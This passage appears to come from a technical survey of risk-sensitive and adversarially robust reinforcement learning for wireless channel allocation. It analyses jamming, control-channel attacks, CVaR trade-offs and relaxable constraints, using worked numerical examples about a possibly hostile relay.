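Zhou and Jiang (2015), in *Towards Optimal Adaptive Wireless Communications in Unknown Environments*, look for a way to choose channels without deciding in advance whether poor ones are jammed or bad by chance. A transmitter learns slowly if it assumes every poor channel is jammed, but it is easy to exploit if it never suspects jamming. In their setting, a receiver repeatedly chooses which channels to listen on. Channel quality may be random, random with occasional disturbances, controlled by a jammer, or random on some channels and jammed on others.

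The algorithm gives each channel a weight that falls exponentially with its estimated losses, and usually chooses channels with high weights. It divides each observed loss by the probability of having chosen that channel. For example, if a jammed channel has a loss of 1 and the receiver listens on it 10% of the time, the algorithm records a loss of 10 when the receiver listens and zero otherwise. The recorded losses average 1, so rarely used channels do not look better than they are. A separate exploration rate for each channel lets the algorithm learn faster when conditions turn out to be random.

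With $n$ channels, $k$ of them in use at a time, the regret after $t$ slots grows at most like

$$k\sqrt{t\,n\ln n}$$

against a jammer that fixes its plan in advance. Ignoring constants, this is about 84,000 packets out of a possible 40 million for 16 channels, four in use and ten million slots. If conditions are random, regret grows only with a power of the logarithm of $t$. The faster rate survives disturbances as long as they do not, on average, shrink the advantage of the best channels by more than half.

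In simulations with random channels, the algorithm did almost as well as one designed for such channels. Every method did much worse against a jammer that adapted to the receiver's last 80 choices. Regret is also a limited measure here, for the reason given earlier for CMDPs with hostile losses.

Zhou and Jiang also report that Thompson sampling performed very well in all four environments, although it has no guarantee against a jammer. They acknowledge that a fully adversarial environment is very hard to simulate, so the simulated jammers may have been too predictable to reveal differences between the methods.

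A jammer can also learn. Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, trained a jammer against several users who were also learning agents, and the jammer significantly reduced their total data rate. In the proposed defence, the users switch between saved policies that behave as differently from each other as possible, which makes the users harder to predict.

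### Losing contact with the central controller

An attacker can do damage without touching the data channels if it blocks the commands that allocate them. Wang, Liu and Lim (2024), in *Wireless Resource Allocation with Collaborative Distributed and Centralized DRL under Control Channel Attacks*, simulated sensors that report to a server. The server sees all the channels and broadcasts how much power each sensor should use on each one. Their remedy is to give every sensor a policy of its own as a fallback:

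$$a_n = \begin{cases} a_n^{\text{central}} & \text{if the command arrives} \\ a_n^{\text{local}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The local policy's only inputs are the sensor's own channels and the time since its last successful report. The central and local policies are first trained separately, without an attacker. They are then trained together while commands go missing, so that each sensor learns to act alongside others that may or may not have received their commands. A critic with access to all the information evaluates the combined actions, but it is needed only during training.

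The harm from lost reports depends on their timing. While no report arrives, the server's uncertainty about a measured quantity grows by

$$P_{t+1} = A^2 P_t + V$$

Here $A$ describes how strongly the quantity amplifies past deviations, and $V$ is the variance of new disturbances. With $A = 1.2$, $V = 1$ and an uncertainty of 1 after each successful report, an isolated loss raises the uncertainty to 2.4. The uncertainty summed over the affected slots is 12 for five separate losses and 44 for five in a row.

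This may explain why, of three simulated attackers that were each active half the time, the one with the longest attacks did the most damage. It changed state in only 10% of slots, so its attacks lasted ten slots on average. Another changed state in 90% of slots, and the remaining one was switched on or off at random, with equal chances in every slot. A limit on how often an attacker can act therefore doesn't fully describe the danger.

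Against this persistent attacker, the method's average error was 13.0% lower than the best alternative's with 6 sensors and 3 data channels, and 52.6% lower with 20 sensors and 10 channels. Both figures are averages over 20 randomly generated systems. The alternatives were central control alone, local control alone, and a combination of central and local policies without joint training. Performance degraded most under central control alone, because a sensor that missed its command sent nothing.

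Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker follows fixed switching probabilities and does not react to the sensors. They also assume no attacks on the short acknowledgements that indicate to each sensor whether its report arrived. Training minimizes average error, so it gives no extra weight to rare periods of very high error.

### Allocation with unknown attack rates

*Efficient Resource Allocation under Adversary Attacks* (Davoodi and Maghsudi, 2025) does limit such rare losses. It considers a general network of computing nodes with a fixed total of defensive resources. Each node has an unknown probability of attack, and an attacked node suffers less damage if it has more resources. The method uses optimisation instead of reinforcement learning.

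In each time slot, the method looks for the allocation with the smallest damage level $\epsilon$ that the network will exceed with probability at most $\alpha$. If $y_i$ is 1 when node $i$ is attacked and $v_i$ is the resulting damage, a safe condition for independent attacks is

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}[y_i]\,v_i + \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\sqrt{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[y_i]\,v_i^2} \le \epsilon$$

This adds three standard deviations to the mean at $\alpha = 10\%$, and almost ten at 1%. The published version has $v_i$ instead of $v_i^2$ under the root, which understates the risk when the damage to a node exceeds 1.

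The condition can be much stricter than necessary. For a single node whose damage is 1 in 5% of slots, it gives a level of 0.70 at $\alpha = 10\%$, although the damage is zero in the other 95%. It can also be too lenient if one intruder attacks many nodes at once, because the formula leaves out the correlation between damage at different nodes.

After each slot, the method updates its estimates from the observed attacks and finds the most efficient way to move resources to where they are needed next. The table shows simulated damage for 100 nodes, averaged over 30 random cases.

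| Method | Damage, 20 slots | Damage, 80 slots |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule based on importance and past attacks | 106.4 | 106.1 |
| Unknown attack rates, learned from observation | 72.0 | 64.1 |
| Known attack rates | 62.6 | 60.9 |
| Knows each attack in advance | 21.1 | 18.5 |

The penalty for not knowing the rates fell from 15% to 5% as the number of slots increased. The much larger gap to the last row remained, because knowing the exact rates is not enough to predict where the next attack will strike.

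The effect of the risk level is less clear. Davoodi and Maghsudi write in one place that damage decreases as $\alpha$ rises, but in another that low values of $\alpha$ give low damage. Because of this contradiction, the experiments do not show how much protection a stricter setting provides.

The attack probabilities are also constant and independent of the allocation, so attacks are equivalent to random failures at an unknown rate. If the opponent instead attacked the least protected node each time, past attack frequencies could be a poor guide to future attacks. Davoodi and Maghsudi leave opponents that adapt to the allocation to future work.

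### How close these studies come to the full problem

None of these studies combines a hidden component, an opponent that responds, a risk measure and constraints. The table sets out what each includes.

| Study | What is unknown or hidden | Opponent | Treatment of risk | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Khalifa and colleagues | Channel statistics | None | Probability of exceeding a loss limit | Number of channels |
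| Gargari and colleagues | Delay along each route | None | CVaR | Buffers and link use |
| Peng and colleagues | Channel changes and interference | None | None | Distance, energy, reliability |
| Liang and Modiano | Other nodes' routing rules | None | None | Link capacities |
| Zhou and Jiang | Type of environment | Fixed or adaptive jammer | None | Number of channels |
| Wang and colleagues, on control channels | Lost commands | Random switching | None | Power |
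| Davoodi and Maghsudi | Attack rates | Fixed attack rates | Limit on high damage | Total resources |

Davoodi and Maghsudi come closest, but their opponent does not respond and their nodes are not specifically wireless. Safehaul has a more suitable risk measure and a wireless setting, but no opponent. Zhou and Jiang model the strongest opponent but measure only average performance. All the performance figures come from simulations, so they don't show how the methods would behave on working radio equipment.

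The parts could not be combined simply by adding their formulas together, because most of the methods rely on feedback that an opponent could falsify. Ben-Khalifa and colleagues assume that acknowledgements are free of errors, and Wang and colleagues assume that they are free from attack. Safehaul relies on its neighbours' delay estimates, Tracking-MaxWeight relies on observing the other nodes' true transmissions, and Davoodi and Maghsudi's method relies on observing every attack after it happens. Zhou and Jiang's study is an exception, because the receiver itself measures what arrives.

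## What caution costs in performance

Even if a relay is sound, an agent that guards against it being hostile gives up reward in ordinary operation, needs more data to learn a good policy, and may never find out whether the relay it avoids is safe. Reducing one of these drawbacks can make another worse. For example, an agent that tests the relay learns more about it but risks an attack.

### Reward given up in ordinary operation

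On average, the relay beats the own link as long as attacks hit fewer than 8% of frames. CVaR at level $\alpha$ counts each attack $1/\alpha$ times, so the break-even probability falls to

$$p^* = 0.08\,\alpha$$

An agent that ranks single frames by CVaR stays on its own link once the attack probability exceeds 4% at the 50% level, 0.8% at the 10% level and 0.08% at the 1% level. The relay yields more on average up to an attack probability of 8%, so an agent using the 10% level gives up average yield between 0.8% and 8%. The table shows how much is lost by staying on the own link, and the last column divides that loss by the attack probability.

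| Attack probability | Relay's mean yield | Relay's CVaR at 10% | Mean yield given up per frame | Given up per attack avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 9.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 750 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 350 |
| 5% | 7.5 | −15 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 8% | 6 | −30 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.5%, the cautious agent uses the relay and gives up nothing. It gives up the most just above the break-even probability. At 1%, it gives up 350 units for every attack it avoids, after subtracting the damage the attack would have done. If the relay is clean and the agent avoids it because it overestimates the risk, it loses the full 4 units per frame, or 40% of the relay's yield.

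The performance lost to caution also depends on the period over which the designer measures risk. If attacks occur independently and CVaR at 10% applies to the total return of 100 frames, using the relay throughout beats using the agent's own link up to an attack probability of about 4.2%. If the relay may instead be permanently bad, the threshold stays at 0.8%.

### Extra data for a cautious objective

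The cost in data is best understood for the entropic risk measure, whose parameter $\beta$ sets how much extra weight bad outcomes get. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, bounded the regret of two learning algorithms, which is the entropic value they lose over all episodes compared with the best policy. Each episode has $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and $T$ is the total number of steps. Both bounds grow with $\sqrt T$, times a polynomial in the size of the problem and the factor

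$$\frac{e^{3\beta H^2}-1}{\beta H^2}$$

They also proved a lower bound. For any algorithm there is an environment in which, with enough long episodes, the expected regret is at least of the order of

$$\frac{e^{\beta H/2}-1}{\beta}\sqrt{T\log T}$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ and $H = 10$, the exponential factor in the upper bound is about $10^{12}$, compared with 3 for an agent that maximises the average return. The factor in the lower bound is 6.5, compared with 5 for the average-maximising agent. The 2020 results proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable, but they left a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds on its size.

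Regret cannot exceed $H$ per episode, so the exponential factor mainly determines how long the agent must learn before the guarantee improves on that limit. The number of episodes needed to bring average regret per episode below a fixed level grows with the square of the factor, which is roughly $e^{\beta H}$.

The growth is unavoidable because an entropic agent's best choice can depend on failures that are too rare to find quickly. Suppose the network assigns a new relay at the start of each episode. The relay is either sound or hostile in every frame, and the transmitter must commit to one route for the whole episode. At $\beta = 0.01$ in the relay's original units, the share of hostile relays that the agent can accept falls steeply as the commitment gets longer:

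| Frames per episode | Largest acceptable share of hostile relays | Sound relays in a row that rule out a larger share with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 47 |
| 10 | 1 in 300 | about 900 |
| 20 | 1 in 18,000 | about 54,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 123 million | about 370 million |

An agent that maximises the average accepts a share of up to 8% at every episode length and needs 36 sound relays in a row. An agent that applies CVaR at 10% to the whole episode accepts up to 0.8% and needs 373 in a row. The amount of data this second agent needs doesn't grow with episode length because CVaR never multiplies a probability by more than $1/\alpha$, whereas the weight that the entropic risk measure gives a loss grows exponentially with the size of the loss.

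The lower bound describes the worst case, and many problems are easier. If attacks are independent from frame to frame, the entropic value of an episode is the sum of the values of its frames, so the agent only has to learn the value of one frame.

Later work removed the avoidable part of the growth. In the 2020 analysis, an error in an estimated value could grow by a factor of $e^{\beta H}$ at every step, or $e^{\beta H^2}$ over an episode. In *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Fei, Yang and colleagues instead tracked the error in the exponential of the value. Exponentials turn the sum of rewards into a product, so each step multiplies the error by at most $e^{\beta}$, or $e^{\beta H}$ over the episode. They also made the algorithm's exploration bonus, a reward for trying rarely used actions, shrink towards the end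 of the episode.

*Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) corrected the 2020 lower bound and proved a tighter one that includes the numbers of states and actions. *Cascaded Gaps* (2022) derived lower bounds that depend on how much better the best action is than the others. These bounds grow exponentially with $H$ when $\beta$ is large, but only linearly when $\beta$ is small.

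*Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) studies how many episodes an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy with high confidence. The best earlier guarantee grew with $e^{2\beta H}$, while the lower bound grew with $e^{\beta H}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of risk aversion and $H$ is the episode length. The paper's algorithm matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the required precision is high. At $\beta = 1$ and $H = 10$, this cuts the exponential factor from 485 million to 22,000. The improvement comes partly from the stopping rule, which bounds the error in the exponential of the value and stops the algorithm once this error is small relative to the exponential itself.

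Their exponent contains the largest total reward an episode can yield, which may be much smaller than $H$ if rewards are sparse. This doesn't help the transmitter, because every frame can yield the maximum reward on a scale where an attacked frame counts as 0 and a clean relay frame as 1.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) closes the same gap for a discounted nested entropic objective. The learner can query a simulator of the true environment for any state and action. The number of samples grows with $e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}$ in both the upper and the lower bound, whereas the earlier guarantee had twice the exponent. The remaining gap between the bounds is polynomial. At a discount factor of 0.9, it is a factor of about 100 for estimating values and at most 10,000 for finding a policy, ignoring constants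 and logarithms.

The lower bound holds even for a learner with a perfect simulator, so a better algorithm cannot remove the remaining exponential growth. A designer can instead choose a smaller $\beta$, shorten the commitment, or use knowledge that rules out the worst case, for example that attacks are independent.

A cautious objective also doesn't make the agent cautious while it learns. The exploration bonus in the 2020 algorithms is proportional to $(e^{\beta H}-1)/\beta$. At $H = 10$, this is 10 for an agent that maximises the average and about 295 at $\beta = 0.5$. Fei and colleagues explain that a more risk-averse agent needs a larger bonus to make up for its uncertainty. The larger bonus makes the agent keep trying an unfamiliar relay for longer, which is acceptable in a simulator, but a transmitter in operation would suffer the attacks.

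### The price of a test

An agent that never uses the relay avoids those attacks but learns nothing about the relay. Suppose 5% of relays are bad, a bad relay attacks one use in five, and a sound one never attacks. The chance of at least one attack in ten trial uses is

$$0.05 \times (1-0.8^{10}) \approx 4.5\%$$

If the transmitter stops at the first attack, the test gains 40 units over its own link when the relay is sound and loses about 27 on average when the relay is bad. The mean gain is about 37 units, but the transmitter has a 4.5% chance of ending up between 10 and 46 units behind.

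Ten clean uses lower the chance of an attack in the next frame from 1% to 0.1%, at which point even an agent that ranks single frames by CVaR at 10% would use the relay. But that agent never starts the test, because a 1% chance of attack gives the relay a CVaR of 5 in the first frame. If the agent applied CVaR at 10% to the total return over ten frames, the test would score 66.6 and its own link 60, so it would run the test. Refusing to test loses an average of 3.8 units per frame for as long as the service lasts, or about 3,800 over 1,000 frames.

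If every bad relay waits to attack until the traffic is valuable, the ten trial uses carry no risk, and the agent learns nothing from them. Suppose the next frame is urgent and has ten times the usual stakes. An agent that assumes attacks are random estimates a 0.1% chance of attack. At that probability, the relay's CVaR is about 94, compared with 60 for the agent's own link, so the agent uses the relay. The true chance is still 5%, which makes the relay's CVaR −150.

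The transmitter can guard against this by never risking more on the relay than it has already gained from using it. Compared with using its own link, the transmitter gains 4 units from each ordinary frame the relay delivers and loses 460 if an urgent frame is attacked, so it should keep urgent frames on its own link until the relay has delivered 115 ordinary ones. If an attack then hits the first urgent frame and the transmitter leaves, it is no worse off than if it had used its own link throughout. This rule requires truthful delivery records but no estimate of how many relays are bad. The transmitter also forgoes 40 units for each urgent frame it withholds from a sound relay.

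### Tracing what caution buys

To choose a risk level, a designer can train policies at several levels and plot the mean return of each against its CVaR. A policy is on the frontier if no other policy is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The frontier shows how much mean return the designer gives up for each improvement in CVaR.

In the previous section's allocation example, each unit of CVaR at 10% that the transmitter gave up bought 2.7 units of mean return if attacks were independent, but only 0.07 if the relay might be bad for good. Those figures assume a fixed share of each frame on the relay. A policy that responds to attacks does much better:

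| Policy when the relay may be bad for good | Mean over 100 frames | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Own link only | 600 | 600 |
| 20% of each frame on the relay | 630 | 180 |
| Relay throughout | 750 | −1,500 |
| Relay until the first attack, then the own link | 978 | 777 |

The last policy beats all the others on both measures, so a designer who chooses among the first three gives up mean return for safety unnecessarily. Before accepting a lower mean return in exchange for safety, a designer should compare the learned policies with simple rules, such as the last policy here or the equal split in Moghimi and Ku's investment test.

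*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) sets the level of caution with a ratio, $k/N$. An ensemble of neural networks estimates the reward of each action. The algorithm repeatedly draws $N$ of these estimates and improves the policy against the average of the $k$ lowest. With $k = N$, the agent maximises the average of all the estimates, and with $k$ much smaller than $N$, it prepares for nearly the worst case. For large $N$, the result approximates CVaR at level $k/N$.

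In one task, the agent received a reward of 1 for naming a handwritten digit correctly and 0.25 for asking for help. After training on digits, it was tested on pictures of clothing. An agent that relied on a single network asked for help less than 2% of the time, while the ensemble agents became more cautious as $k/N$ fell. This kind of caution barely reduces reward in familiar situations, because when the networks agree on a digit, the ensemble gives the same answer whatever the ratio. Like the driving ensemble described earlier, it gives no protection against a relay with a long clean record.

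### Risk levels that change over time

The right risk level may change during operation, for example when the traffic becomes more valuable. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Risk-Averse Learning with Varying Risk Levels*, study a learner that receives a CVaR level $\alpha_t$ at each step. It makes a decision, such as how to split its traffic, and incurs a random loss. Unlike in reinforcement learning, its decisions don't affect later states. One of their two algorithms samples several losses and adjusts the decision to reduce the average of the worst fraction $\alpha_t$ of them.

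They compare the learner with the best decision for each separate step. With enough samples, its regret over $T$ steps is at most of the order of

$$T^{2/3}\,(V_f+V_\alpha)^{1/3}$$

where $V_f$ is the total change in the cost functions and $V_\alpha$ the total change in the risk level. If the costs stay the same and the level moves once from 50% to 10%, the bound over 1,000 steps is about 74, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the level switches between these values at every step, the bound is about 740 and grows in proportion to $T$, so it no longer guarantees that the learner keeps up.

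Stricter levels also need more samples. The bound on the error in each adjustment's direction is proportional to $1/(\alpha_t\sqrt{n_t})$, where $n_t$ is the number of samples, so keeping the same bound when moving from 50% to 10% takes 25 times as many samples. $V_\alpha$ only partly reflects this difficulty. A move from 100% to 50% adds 0.5 to it and a move from 2% to 1% adds only 0.01, although both halve the relay's break-even probability.

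The theory takes the levels as given, so a designer has to decide what should change them. Relaxing the level after a quiet period would help a patient opponent. If 20 clean frames moved the level from 10% to 50%, the break-even probability would rise from 0.8% to 4%, and a hostile relay could cause this just by behaving well for 20 frames. The level should instead depend on things the relay cannot influence, such as the value of the traffic.

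### Limits that can move

A designer who sets limits on harm may not know in advance whether any policy can meet them. An operator may have to divide a fixed budget among many users, for example, before finding out what each of them needs. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the policy and the limits together. In the notation used earlier for constrained problems, with expected reward $R(\pi)$, expected cost $C(\pi)$ and limit $d$, their problem is

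$$\max_{\pi,\,u}\; R(\pi) - h(u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d+u$$

The algorithm can relax the limit by an amount $u$, but it then incurs a penalty $h(u)$ that the designer sets. It relaxes the limit until the marginal penalty $h'(u)$ equals the marginal gain in reward, which is the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. With a quadratic penalty $h(u) = ku^2$, the relaxation is $\lambda/(2k)$. If there are several limits, the algorithm gives the most relaxation to those that hold back the most reward relative to their penalty.

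In the relay example with a 1% limit on attacked frames, the multiplier is 30. At $k = 1500$, the limit rises to 2%, and the relay carries 40% of the traffic instead of 20%. Doubling $k$ halves the relaxation, so the limit is 1.5% and the relay's share is 30%.

The transmitter could have met the original limit, but the limit was relaxed under the quadratic penalty because the first small relaxation adds almost no penalty. To keep feasible limits in place, a designer would need a penalty that starts above 30 units per extra attack and does not reward tightening the limit. Such a penalty has a kink at the original limit, but the paper's convergence theorems assume a smooth penalty.

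Ding and colleagues tested their resilient method, which can relax its limits, on a simulated robot that had to spend as much time as possible in one area and a minimum time in each of two others. They chose minimum times that no policy could meet. A method with fixed limits produced a policy that neglected the main area, while the resilient method divided the robot's time among all three and earned more reward. When they increased the penalty for relaxing the limits, the resilient method relaxed them less. The theory assumes that each policy's values are known exactly, and they leave learning from samples to future work.

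These results support using adjustable limits when the designer may have set them wrong. If no policy can meet a fixed limit, the agent neglects its task until someone intervenes. A penalty for relaxing the limit, set in advance, makes the trade-off between the limit and the task predictable.

However, an opponent can exploit a movable limit. Suppose it jams the transmitter's own link, cutting the link's yield from 6 units to 3. Each frame moved to the relay now gains 4.5 units, the multiplier rises from 30 to 90, and at $k = 1500$ the limit rises to 4%. The relay's share of the traffic rises from 40% to 80%, which is what an opponent who controls the relay wants. With a fixed limit of 1%, the share would stay at 20% no matter how strong the jamming was. A fixed limit is also easier to audit, because an inspector can compare the attack rate with a number that the agent cannot change.

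When part of the environment may be hostile, there is a stronger case for fixing the maximum exposure in advance and letting the limit vary only below it. With a maximum of 2% attacked frames, the algorithm could still raise the relay's share to 40% in normal operation, but an attacker could not push that share any higher by jamming the agent's own link.
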